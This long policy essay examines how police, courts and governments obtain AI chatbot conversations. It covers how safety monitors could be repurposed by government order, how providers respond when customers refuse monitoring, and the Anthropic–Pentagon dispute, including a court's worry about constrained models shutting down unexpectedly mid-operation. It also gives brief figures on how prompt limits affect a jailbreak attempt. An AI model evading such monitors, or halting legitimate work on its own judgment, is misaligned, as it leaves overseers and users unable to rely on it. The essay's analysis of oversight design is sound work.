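| Subpoena from police or a grand jury | Relevance to an investigation, usually without a judge's approval | Name, payment details, login times |
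| Court order for records | Specific facts suggesting that the records matter to a criminal case | Other account records, but not recent text |
| Search warrant | Probable cause, to a judge | The text of conversations |
| National security letter | The FBI's own certification of relevance | Basic account records |
| Foreign intelligence surveillance order | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, to a special court | Text, normally in secret |
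| Discovery order in a lawsuit | Relevance and proportion | Material held by a party to the suit, including strangers' conversations |
| Emergency request | Nothing, because the company may refuse | Whatever the company discloses to prevent death or serious injury |

A friendly email from the detective doesn't oblige the hospital to release anything. If he returns with a warrant or a court order, HIPAA lets the hospital release charts, but under a court order it may release only what the order covers. Releasing records from addiction treatment programs usually requires a special court order, which could matter in an opioid case.

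Courts have not settled whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who is hearing the lawsuits over the shooting, found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She was deciding whether to seal court papers, so she did not rule that police can read chats without a warrant. If a later court put chatbots outside the Act, police would still have to respect the Fourth Amendment, but users would lose the rule that normally stops a provider from disclosing their text in response to a civil subpoena.

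Police already use warrants to get prompts. In October 2025 Forbes described the first known warrant of this kind. Federal agents were chatting undercover with the suspected administrator of child abuse websites. He mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts, and the agents got a warrant that required OpenAI to identify whoever had typed them. They eventually identified him by other means. Police ordinarily use a warrant to get the conversations of a suspect they have already identified, but here they used one to find out who had written prompts they already had. To comply with such a warrant, a company may have to search the conversations of people who aren't suspected of anything.

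### Whether the text still exists

A court can also order a company to stop deleting data. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles, and wanted ChatGPT's conversations as evidence of how the product used those articles. OpenAI's objection in the case, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), quotes the order of May 13, 2025, to "preserve and segregate all output log data". OpenAI therefore had to keep even chats users had deleted, which it would normally have erased within 30 days.

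The order covered people on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and companies using the API without zero data retention (ZDR), according to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025). It did not cover Enterprise or Edu customers, or the ZDR interface, where OpenAI had no stored text to keep. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but it kept a limited set of chats dated April to September 2025 because the publishers still wanted them.

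The publishers then asked for a sample of 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search those 20 million itself and hand over only those involving the publishers' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026. He found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order restricting the publishers' use of the material gave users enough protection. Conversations unrelated to the news could still be relevant to OpenAI's defense that its copying was fair use.

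Sampling protects individual conversations better than it protects people who have many of them. OpenAI held tens of billions of conversations. If the total was 20 billion, a sample of 20 million would include one in a thousand. Someone with 1,000 conversations would then have a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of having at least one in the sample.

In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the publishers asked for sanctions, and a lawyer for some of them accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). By early November the judge had not ruled on whether the copying was fair use (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US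 government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

The users whose chats were at stake had no say. At least one asked to join the case, and Judge Wang refused. Judge Stein reasoned that users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily, unlike people whose calls the government had secretly recorded. That is true, but a user who lets OpenAI process a question about her illness has not agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers study it.

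The hospital is safest if nobody stores the text of its conversations with the AI. The newer monitoring systems partly remove that protection because they keep a rolling month of encrypted conversations in the customer's own storage. A hospital that could once truthfully tell the detective that no record existed may now have one. If the patient's family threatens to sue, the hospital has to suspend deletion of anything relevant, because a 30-day schedule does not excuse destroying evidence after a dispute begins.

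### Keys, notice and objections

If the hospital holds the only usable key, serving a warrant on the provider gets the detective account records, any alerts and some encrypted text. The detective then has to go to the hospital. This helps the hospital because its lawyers can check that the warrant covers this physician and this week before anyone opens a record. It helps the physician less, since the hospital may want to blame her for the death.

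The hospital may not be able to warn her. Under the Stored Communications Act, a judge can forbid a provider from telling anyone about a demand if notice might endanger someone, cause a suspect to flee or lead someone to destroy evidence. National security letters often carry a similar ban. The hospital's contract should require the provider to refer police to the hospital where possible, and to notify the hospital of any demand unless the law forbids it, in which case the provider should do so when the ban expires.

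A company that receives a subpoena can ask a judge to narrow or cancel it before complying. A warrant usually allows the search to take place before any challenge is heard, but the two sides can still agree on how to handle disputed material. In the fraud case against the businessman Bradley Heppner, FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude. The judge's opinion, *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), notes that prosecutors agreed to leave the documents unread until he decided whether they were privileged. The hospital could ask for the same treatment of other patients' charts.

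Narrow objections to disclosure have done better than broad ones. OpenAI wanted to keep all the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats out of public view, citing the Canadian police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act. Judge Corley rejected all three grounds. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that she did allow redactions of weapon-making instructions and references to third parties. She ordered the plaintiffs to file their complaints, which describe the chats, on December 8, but left the complete logs for the two sides to discuss further.

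A company can also contest the authority of whoever is asking. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February 2026 about its dealings with the Tumbler Ridge shooter, opened an investigation in June after the company did not comply, and ordered it in September to produce the records. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), from The Canadian Press. The provincial government had also asked for the shooter's chats, and OpenAI refused, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). OpenAI was entitled to insist on a proper legal process, but it was also protecting records that could be used against it in court. When a company cites user privacy, a judge should ask whose interest the claim serves, especially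 if the user is dead and the company is the defendant.

### Should a chatbot keep secrets like a doctor?

Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, argues in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that the law should protect users' conversations with AI much more strongly. People now tell AI systems things they would tell a doctor or lawyer, he says, and society protects conversations with doctors and lawyers because it benefits when people can speak freely. He would make exceptions for automated systems that look for serious misuse and for possible human review of the most critical cases, such as threats to someone's life.

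Judge Rakoff took nearly the opposite view in Heppner's case. Heppner had used Claude, without his lawyers' direction, to prepare reports on his possible defense, and later gave them to his lawyers. Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not apply, partly because Claude is not a lawyer. Heppner also could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on conversations and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. And he had not used Claude to get legal advice, since Claude disclaims giving any. The separate protection for lawyers' working papers did not apply either, because no lawyer had asked for the reports.

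Rakoff's reasoning about confidentiality could apply the most widely. He quoted the January order in the New York Times case to support the view that users lack substantial privacy interests in chats they voluntarily disclose to a public platform. In that case, Judge Stein was considering a large anonymized sample of chats under a protective order. Six weeks after that order, the same reasoning helped prosecutors read a named defendant's preparations for his own trial.

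Other judges may not follow Rakoff's ruling. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case, a federal court in Michigan reached the opposite conclusion about a woman who was representing herself and had used ChatGPT (AI Law Wiki, *United States v Heppner*). The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because a person without a lawyer has to do a lawyer's preparation herself. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call Rakoff's ruling flawed and worry that it threatens access to the legal services that AI can provide. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out that Rakoff did not decide what happens when a lawyer directs the client to use AI, or when the tool is not public.

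The hospital has a much stronger claim to confidentiality if its contract forbids training and limits disclosure than if it relies on a consumer privacy policy. But Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) warns that the reasoning in *Heppner* also applies to some business services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. A physician who asks the hospital's assistant whether she could be sued over the overdose should assume that the family's lawyer may read the question.

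Altman is right that candor has value. A privilege would not have to protect a user planning a poisoning, since American law already denies privilege to someone who seeks a lawyer's help in committing a crime. A narrow privilege for people seeking medical or legal help from a chatbot seems reasonable. It should belong to the user, as attorney-client privilege belongs to the client, so that she could waive it and the company could not invoke it against her wishes. A privilege for all conversations with AI would be much harder to justify, because it would hide ordinary business records just because someone typed them into a chatbot.

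### When the company has to decide whether to call the police

Doctors' confidentiality comes with duties. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. On December 7, 2026, OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, arguing that it has no such duty, though it wants users' conversations to be protected like those with a doctor. The two positions are compatible, since lawyers also have a duty of confidentiality, and in most American states they may, but need not, reveal a client's plan to kill. Even so, legislators who create a privilege for conversations with chatbots would have good reason to attach a duty to it.

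What OpenAI knew, and when, is still in dispute. OpenAI banned the shooter's account in June 2025, and she then opened another. British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police and that management overruled them. No court has tested that allegation. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI responds that ChatGPT refused her over 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. Those figures support its claim that the safeguards on individual answers often worked. They also weaken its position on reporting, because a user whom ChatGPT refused that often would be fairly easy to notice. By September the company faced 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

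Seek Your Sounds reports that OpenAI wanted to avoid over-enforcing its reporting rule, partly because a visit from the police can be distressing. *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account* quotes an OpenAI executive who wrote after the shooting that the company would now refer such an account to police. The earlier worry was still reasonable, because the emergency physician's question about lethal doses would look alarming to an officer who knew nothing else about her. A good rule would have someone check the context quickly and then tell the police only what they need to find the person and understand the threat.

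A provider that sends its alerts to customers instead of reading the text also leaves this decision to them. A hospital security officer who sees a credible threat may be the only person who can call anyone. HIPAA permits disclosure to prevent a serious and imminent threat, but the officer needs to know in advance whom he may call and who can authorize the call.

American law gives providers much less discretion over child sexual abuse images. A company that learns of apparent abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. OpenAI therefore keeps flagged images for people to review even under zero data retention (ZDR). The law deliberately does not require companies to search for such material, which helps prosecutors. Courts have mostly accepted evidence from companies' searches because the companies chose to search.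 If the government required the search, a defendant could argue that the company was acting as its agent and needed a warrant.

### Thirty years of argument about encryption

Governments have long objected to systems that their makers can't open. A judge can authorize police to search a house or a bank deposit box, or to tap a telephone line. But if two people use end-to-end encryption, only their own devices hold the keys, and police may get nothing from the company that carries the messages, even with a valid warrant in a serious case. Officials argue that no private company should be able to put evidence beyond a judge's reach, and they point to abused children whom investigators could identify if they could see the images.

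In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip for encrypting telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of it. With every call, the chip sent a block of data that let police recover the key for that call once they had both halves. The receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit checksum and refused the call if the checksum was wrong. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze noticed that the checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed and then hold an encrypted call that police could not open. The flaw favored people determined to evade the police, while ordinary users would have had their keys on file. Few people bought the chip, and the government dropped it.

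*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson and colleagues, 2015), written by many of the leading specialists, including Blaze, sets out the engineers' case against guaranteed police access. Modern systems often delete keys after use so that a thief who breaks in today cannot read last month's messages. Guaranteed access would mean keeping those keys, and whoever stored them would become a target for criminals and foreign spies. The extra machinery would also add flaws, and a company that built access for one government would find it hard to refuse other governments.

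Break-ins at telephone companies before and after the paper was published support its warnings about added flaws and attractive targets. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about a hundred people, including the prime minister. In 2024, American officials discovered that Chinese hackers had broken into telephone companies' systems, reportedly including those that handle court-ordered wiretaps. The evidence on how often encryption blocks the police is weaker. The FBI said for months that it could not open nearly 7,800 phones in one year, then admitted in 2018 that it had overcounted. The Washington Post reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

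To avoid the problem of stored keys, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, proposed in 2018 that a messaging company silently add the police to a chat as an extra participant. The encryption would stay as strong as before, and the police would need legal authority for each target, much as they do for a wiretap. Apple, Google, Microsoft and dozens of others objected that the company would have to deceive its users about who was in the conversation. Users also couldn't rely on the list of participants to show whether an outsider had exploited the same feature.

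Another approach is to scan messages or photos on the user's own device before encryption. In 2021 Apple announced a plan for iPhones to compare photos bound for its cloud storage with fingerprints of known abuse images. A person at Apple would look only after about 30 matches. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), many of the same specialists replied that a government could add other pictures to the list and that users could not tell what was on it. Levy and Robinson later argued that each entry could require agreement from several independent child protection groups. Apple dropped the plan in 2022, and in 2023 its director of user privacy gave the same reason as the critics, that users could not know whether the tool had been reconfigured to look for something else.

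Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act, the government can order a company to maintain the technical ability to provide data, though it needs separate authority to look at anyone's data. The company may not disclose the order. In February 2025 the Washington Post revealed that Apple had received an order covering encrypted backups worldwide. Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new British users and challenged the order before a tribunal, which refused to keep the basic facts of the case secret. In August the American director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But by October 2025 the Financial Times was reporting a new order limited to British users' data, and Apple still wasn't offering the feature in Britain.

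### Ordering a safety monitor to look for something else

These arguments apply only partly to AI. A messaging company can carry a message without reading it, but a model has to process the words in readable form to answer them. Providers already run software that scans customers' conversations for signs of danger, even when the stored copies are encrypted with the customer's key. The engineers' best advice about messaging was not to build the means of access. AI providers have already built it, for good reasons, and a government would only need to change what the software looks for.

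A state that prosecutes abortion might order a provider to make its monitor flag conversations about ending a pregnancy. Physicians also use one of the abortion drugs to treat miscarriages, so the monitor would flag many conversations about ordinary care. If the monitor is a language model that follows written instructions, adding this category might take one sentence, whereas adding to Apple's list of known images required someone to supply a picture.

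Some safeguards that protect the text would do little here. A customer-managed key stops the provider's staff from opening a record, but the monitor already has access, so it can report on the new subject without anyone else reading the record. Limiting the size of alerts wouldn't help much either. If a monitor has 16 categories and 4 levels of severity, adding a seventeenth category raises the number of possible alerts only from 64 to 68, so an alert can leak barely more of the text than before. Yet a single alert in the new category could be enough to start an investigation of a physician. A contract that forbids the provider to add the category voluntarily can't excuse it from obeying a valid order.

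Attested code helps more, because the hospital's key service would refuse a monitor whose fingerprint had changed. The fingerprint has to cover the monitor's program, instructions and list of categories, or the provider could change any of them unnoticed. The hospital also needs attestation for the machine that runs the model, because an altered monitor could read the prompt there before the hospital's key is involved. A public log of approved versions makes a change harder to hide, even when the provider is forbidden to disclose the order that caused it.

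Dividing approval among several parties helps only if one government can't command them all. Two American government agencies held the halves of each Clipper chip's key, so the split would have hindered a dishonest official more than a determined administration. An independent reviewer in another country would be harder to coerce, but the hospital would then have to consider what that country's government might demand.

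Hardware can expose an order or make it harder to carry out, but someone with lawful power over both the provider and the hospital can still enforce it, so legal limits are also needed. In the United States, a compelled search of every customer's conversations would face a serious Fourth Amendment challenge, because police normally need grounds to suspect someone before reading that person's text. Such a challenge takes time and would protect people outside the country much less. A statute could forbid any authority to add subjects to a safety monitor, and could keep the monitor's alerts out of evidence except in cases of the serious misuse it was built to find. Providers that want hospitals to accept monitoring have a commercial reason to lobby for that statute. Police would lose some evidence, but they could still take a warrant for a named physician to the hospital.

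## Acting when permission is refused or withdrawn

A customer such as a hospital may ask for zero data retention before sending its first prompt, refuse to show a flagged record, or withdraw from an agreement it signed a year ago. The provider then has to decide how to respond, usually without a warrant and without knowing whether the customer is a careful hospital or a front for somebody dangerous.

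### Why a few refusals can matter

In an invented example, a provider has 10,000 customers, of whom 20 misuse its model, and it catches 80 percent of the misusers whose traffic it can monitor.

| Who refuses monitoring | Misusers still monitored | Misusers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 16 |
| A random tenth of customers | 18 | About 14 |
| 1,000 customers, including 15 of the misusers | 5 | 4 |

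If 1,000 of a provider's 10,000 customers refuse monitoring, the provider catches less than a third as many misusers when most misusers are among those who refuse. The number of honest customers who refuse does not affect how many misusers it catches. So a provider that announces it monitors 90 percent of its customers has disclosed very little about how much misuse it catches.

The table overstates the loss from refusal because it leaves out the monitoring that continues afterward. Under zero data retention, real-time classifiers still screen each request. If they caught 40 percent of the 15 misusers who refused, the total caught would rise from 4 to 10.

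Defenders of refusal reply, probably correctly, that most customers refuse because they owe confidentiality to someone else. The banks, hospitals and law firms that objected to Anthropic's 30-day rule gave such reasons. But the evidence is mostly what large, reputable companies told a provider, and someone misusing a model would give the same reasons. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how often customers with zero retention misuse models compared with other customers.

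The problem remains even if the reply is right. In the table's worst case, 985 of the 1,000 refusals are honest. A customer who refuses monitoring is 27 times as likely to be a misuser as one who accepts it, but that likelihood is only 1.5 percent. Treating refusal as a sign of guilt would therefore be unfair, but checking who is refusing is sensible. If the provider let only vetted organizations refuse, and one misuser got through the vetting, the provider would still catch about 15 misusers.

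### Milder responses

Sometimes the provider should accept the refusal. If a hospital won't let an auditor read patient charts, the auditor can still learn a good deal from invented ones. If the hospital won't share prompts to improve an unrelated product, its refusal puts nobody in danger. A provider that never accepts a refusal isn't asking for consent. But accepting one is hard to defend after a specific sign of serious misuse, because doing so protects the customer's privacy while leaving the intended victim in danger.

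The provider can also investigate using its own business records, which show what a customer bought and how much it used. Microsoft did this in 2025, after The Guardian reported allegations on August 6 that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid this use, but the company does not open customers' files in this type of investigation. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), a message to employees from the company's president, says investigators instead examined financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. On September 25 Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the ministry's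 subscriptions, including certain storage and AI services.

The review is good evidence that a company can enforce its terms without reading customers' content. It is weaker evidence that business records can uncover misuse, because Microsoft was following up a newspaper report. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. Invoices can show that a customer stores an unusual amount of data, but not that the data are phone calls. Most misuse will never attract a newspaper's attention, so a provider that relies on business records also needs a way for employees and outsiders to report what they know.

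A better response is to offer a weaker model, as Anthropic did when it kept older models available to customers who rejected its retention rule. The customer keeps a useful service, and a misuser gets less capable help. But a weaker model may misread more patient charts. If it averaged one hallucination per summary instead of ChatEHR's 0.73, 1,000 summaries would contain 270 more hallucinations, and the patients affected would not have refused anything. The provider would also have to revise its list of available models regularly, because a model that counts as weaker now may have been the most dangerous one a year ago.

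Restricting particular functions is usually fairer. A hospital needs summaries and answers about doses but seldom needs an agent that searches networks for weaknesses. A provider could switch off that function for unmonitored accounts and keep the others available. The hospital's security staff, who might have a legitimate use for it, could accept monitoring on a separate account.

Limiting how many prompts a user can send also helps, though less than it seems to. The attacker who had a 92 percent chance of success with 500 variations of a forbidden prompt would have only about a 10 percent chance with 20. But with a limit of 20 a day, a patient attacker could try all 500 in 25 days.

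### Suspending service

Suspension works immediately and doesn't require anyone to read the customer's text. But it also ends whatever view the provider had of the customer's activity, and the customer may carry on elsewhere. The Guardian reported, according to GeekWire, that the Israeli unit moved its data in early August and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to The Guardian. If the report is right, the data had left weeks before Microsoft announced that it had disabled the storage. Microsoft still had good reason to stop providing services for a use that its terms forbid, but this may not have ended the surveillance.

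A sudden suspension can hurt honest customers more than it hurts a misuser. A misuser opens another account, while hospital physicians who rely on an assistant lose it mid-shift. Unless somebody is in immediate danger, the provider should give the hospital time to switch to another model.

### Opening records in an emergency

Suppose a woman contacts the provider at 1 a.m. to report that a technician at the hospital has threatened to poison her. At 2 a.m. the hospital's account triggers a high-severity alert about poisons. The hospital's security officer doesn't answer the phone.

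Many hospital record systems let a clinician open a restricted chart without prior approval by stating a reason. Staff call this "breaking the glass", and privacy officers check the access afterward. A provider could handle a flagged conversation in the same way. With a two-of-three split key, the provider and the independent reviewer could open the conversation at 2:15 and explain why to the hospital in the morning. They would have to set this up beforehand. If only the hospital's key opens the record and nobody there is awake to use it, the provider can't read the conversation, even if the contract allows emergency access.

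An alert by itself should not count as an emergency, because most alerts are probably false. The woman's call changes the 2 a.m. case because it is independent evidence that a particular person is in imminent danger.

Later review is useful only if the reviewer is willing to find fault. A reviewer will nearly always decide that a colleague who feared a murder acted reasonably. It is better to have an outsider do the review, show the result to the hospital, and publish yearly totals. If a provider opened 200 records in a year and confirmed the danger in only three, its definition of an emergency is probably too loose. Whoever opens a record should see only the flagged conversation, with names removed unless they are needed to find the victim.

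### Going to court, and customers who control the law

A provider cannot issue a warrant, but it can tell the police or a regulator what it knows, and they may then use warrants or fines. It can also sue the customer for breach of contract and ask a judge for the relevant records. An advantage of going through the courts is that a neutral judge decides, and can order the hospital to produce text that only the hospital can decrypt. But this is slow, and it requires grounds for suspicion, which the provider may lack because it couldn't read anything. A refusal alone should not justify a warrant against a laboratory, though a run of serious alerts together with odd billing records might.

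A provider has even less power when its customer is the government. In 2026 the US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to drop these limits, and warned that he might otherwise use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without them. Anthropic refused on February 26. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, barring it from supplying national security systems.

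The two sides gave very different accounts of what Anthropic could see and control. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes a memo in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, wrote that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto" and could disable or alter Claude during military operations. He also accused it of demanding an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later said this referred to a December 2025 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit.

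Anthropic replied that it could neither monitor the Department's use of its model nor interfere with it. The Department used a special version, Claude Gov, through cloud companies and contractors. Software recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores or the prompts, and the software could not block anything. Anthropic also could not alter a deployed model or shut it down. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, treated these facts as undisputed and noted that the government had backed away from its claim about backdoor access.

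Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Judge Lin noted that the record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the operation's morality or something else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Department that the company did not object to that use.

So Anthropic had kept the right to forbid two uses but had no technical means of detecting them. OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Department at the end of February, criticized this approach in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It argued that other labs had relied mainly on usage policies, and that its own limits were easier to enforce because it runs the safety software.

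| | Claude Gov, according to the court | OpenAI's service, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On cloud and contractors' platforms; Anthropic only supplies it | In the cloud only, with safety software that OpenAI runs |
| What the provider can see | No prompts or risk scores | Classifiers check for forbidden uses; OpenAI does not specify what its staff may read |
| Control after deployment | None over a model already in use | OpenAI can update its classifiers |
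| Provider's staff | They answer the Department's feedback and requests | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances take part |
| Permitted uses | Those in Anthropic's policy, with the two prohibitions | All lawful purposes, with limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions |

If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Department accepted more inspection from OpenAI than it ever had from Anthropic. This suggests that it objected less to providers monitoring the military's use than to providers deciding what the military may do. OpenAI's limits also follow the government's own rules more closely than Anthropic's did. For example, OpenAI's contract prohibits the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. An amendment in March went further on surveillance by prohibiting deliberate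 tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies.

OpenAI is right that a limit nobody can check depends entirely on trust. But a classifier may be poor at recognizing the uses OpenAI has ruled out. A request to match names across several databases could be lawful if the people are foreign and unlawful if they are American, and the prompt may not show which. The clauses OpenAI published also don't cover what happens if its classifier flags a use the Department considers lawful. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke it, but it might hesitate after Anthropic's experience.

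Google appears to have given up more. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* quotes reported contract language that gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks.

Two courts have ruled differently on the government's designations of Anthropic. On August 27 Judge Lin set aside one designation. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the law concerned covert sabotage rather than open disagreement over a contract. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, under a law that it read more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply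 Label* (2026) reports that the majority held that the risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The lack of a kill switch did not reassure the majority, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and the Department can't keep using old ones forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

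That reasoning is discouraging for a provider that hopes to win a customer's trust by giving up its ability to see the customer's work. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

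### Models the provider never sees in use

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The developer then receives no prompts, so a hospital running such a model has no developer monitoring to refuse. Some licenses forbid harmful uses, but the developer would learn of a breach only from someone else. Users can also retrain the model to remove much of its safety training.

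If the hospital rents machines to run the model, the host still knows who pays and how much computing they use, and it can suspend the account. Microsoft's review shows roughly how much such records reveal. Confidential computing would leave the host with even less information, and a hospital that runs the model on its own machines has no host.

The hospital can see everything, so most of the oversight falls to it. It has to run its own scanner, keep its own log and find people to review alerts. This may be the best arrangement for patients, because their charts never leave the building. It works badly for a laboratory whose director is developing a weapon, because the director would be in charge of the monitoring.

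Regulators keep their powers over whoever uses an open-weight model. A privacy authority can demand a hospital's records whichever model the hospital runs. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will also require organizations that use high-risk systems, such as software for emergency triage, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Regulators and auditors can examine open-weight models more easily than closed ones because they can download the full weights, which closed providers rarely share with outsiders. But they can't tell from the weights how people are using the model, and ordering the developer to withdraw it would not delete copies people already have. Testing before release therefore matters more for open-weight models than for models that a provider can later restrict.

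Open-weight models also limit what a provider can achieve by being strict. If it suspends everyone who refuses monitoring, some misusers will move to models that no provider monitors. Honest hospitals can move as well, but they may have to accept a less capable model and will have to pay for their own monitoring. A provider that wants to remain able to observe both groups has a reason to try restricting their access before suspending it.

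### A model refusal clause

A contract should settle these questions before anyone refuses, and the rulings on Anthropic suggest what it should include. Judge Lin faulted the Department for acting without notifying the company first and for never explaining why less intrusive measures would not work. She also found that the official negotiating the contract had written the risk assessment, although the Department's regulations assign that job to another under secretary. The appeals court accepted that the matter was urgent, so it was more willing to let the Department act first and hear Anthropic's objections later. A contract can include both approaches if it reserves the urgent procedure for real emergencies.

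Advance notice has a precedent in federal purchasing. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes a proposed clause that would give contractors written notice and a chance to correct a problem before termination for cause. Appeals also have to be quick. The Defense Department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June 2026, according to MeriTalk, and Judge Lin's ruling two months later did not require it to return.

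The following clause is written for a hospital (the customer) and a provider that share an independent reviewer. The time limits are suggestions.

1. The customer may refuse any inspection that this contract does not require, and may withdraw permission at any time. Refusal is not a breach of contract or evidence of misuse.
2. Withdrawal takes effect within 24 hours for new records. Records flagged earlier for serious misuse stay encrypted until the parties resolve the flag, for at most 90 days.
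3. The provider may respond to a refusal only if specific evidence suggests serious misuse, or if the refusal removes monitoring that this contract requires for a particular model or function.
4. The provider must choose the mildest response that deals with the risk. Before suspending service, it must explain in writing why business records, a different model or restricted functions would not be enough.
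5. The provider must give 30 days' written notice if the customer has refused required monitoring, and five working days' notice if it suspects misuse. The customer may use this time to correct the problem. If notice would help a suspect within the customer's leadership, the reviewer may approve a delay of up to 14 days.
6. If specific evidence shows that someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the provider may suspend the account at once. With the reviewer's agreement, it may also open the records connected to that evidence, if the customer cannot be reached within an hour or its leadership is suspected. It must notify the customer within 24 hours, or after any delay the reviewer approves under term 5. An outside examiner who took no part in the decision must review it within seven days.
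7. A panel appointed by the provider makes every decision under this clause except those given to the reviewer or the examiner. Nobody who sells to the customer, negotiates with it or is investigating it may serve on the panel.
8. The customer may appeal to the reviewer, who must decide within five working days, or within 48 hours if the decision affects patient care. If the reviewer approved the original decision, the outside examiner hears the appeal. A suspension ends after 14 days unless the reviewer extends it.
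9. This clause does not limit the powers of courts or regulators, or either party's duty to report a crime.
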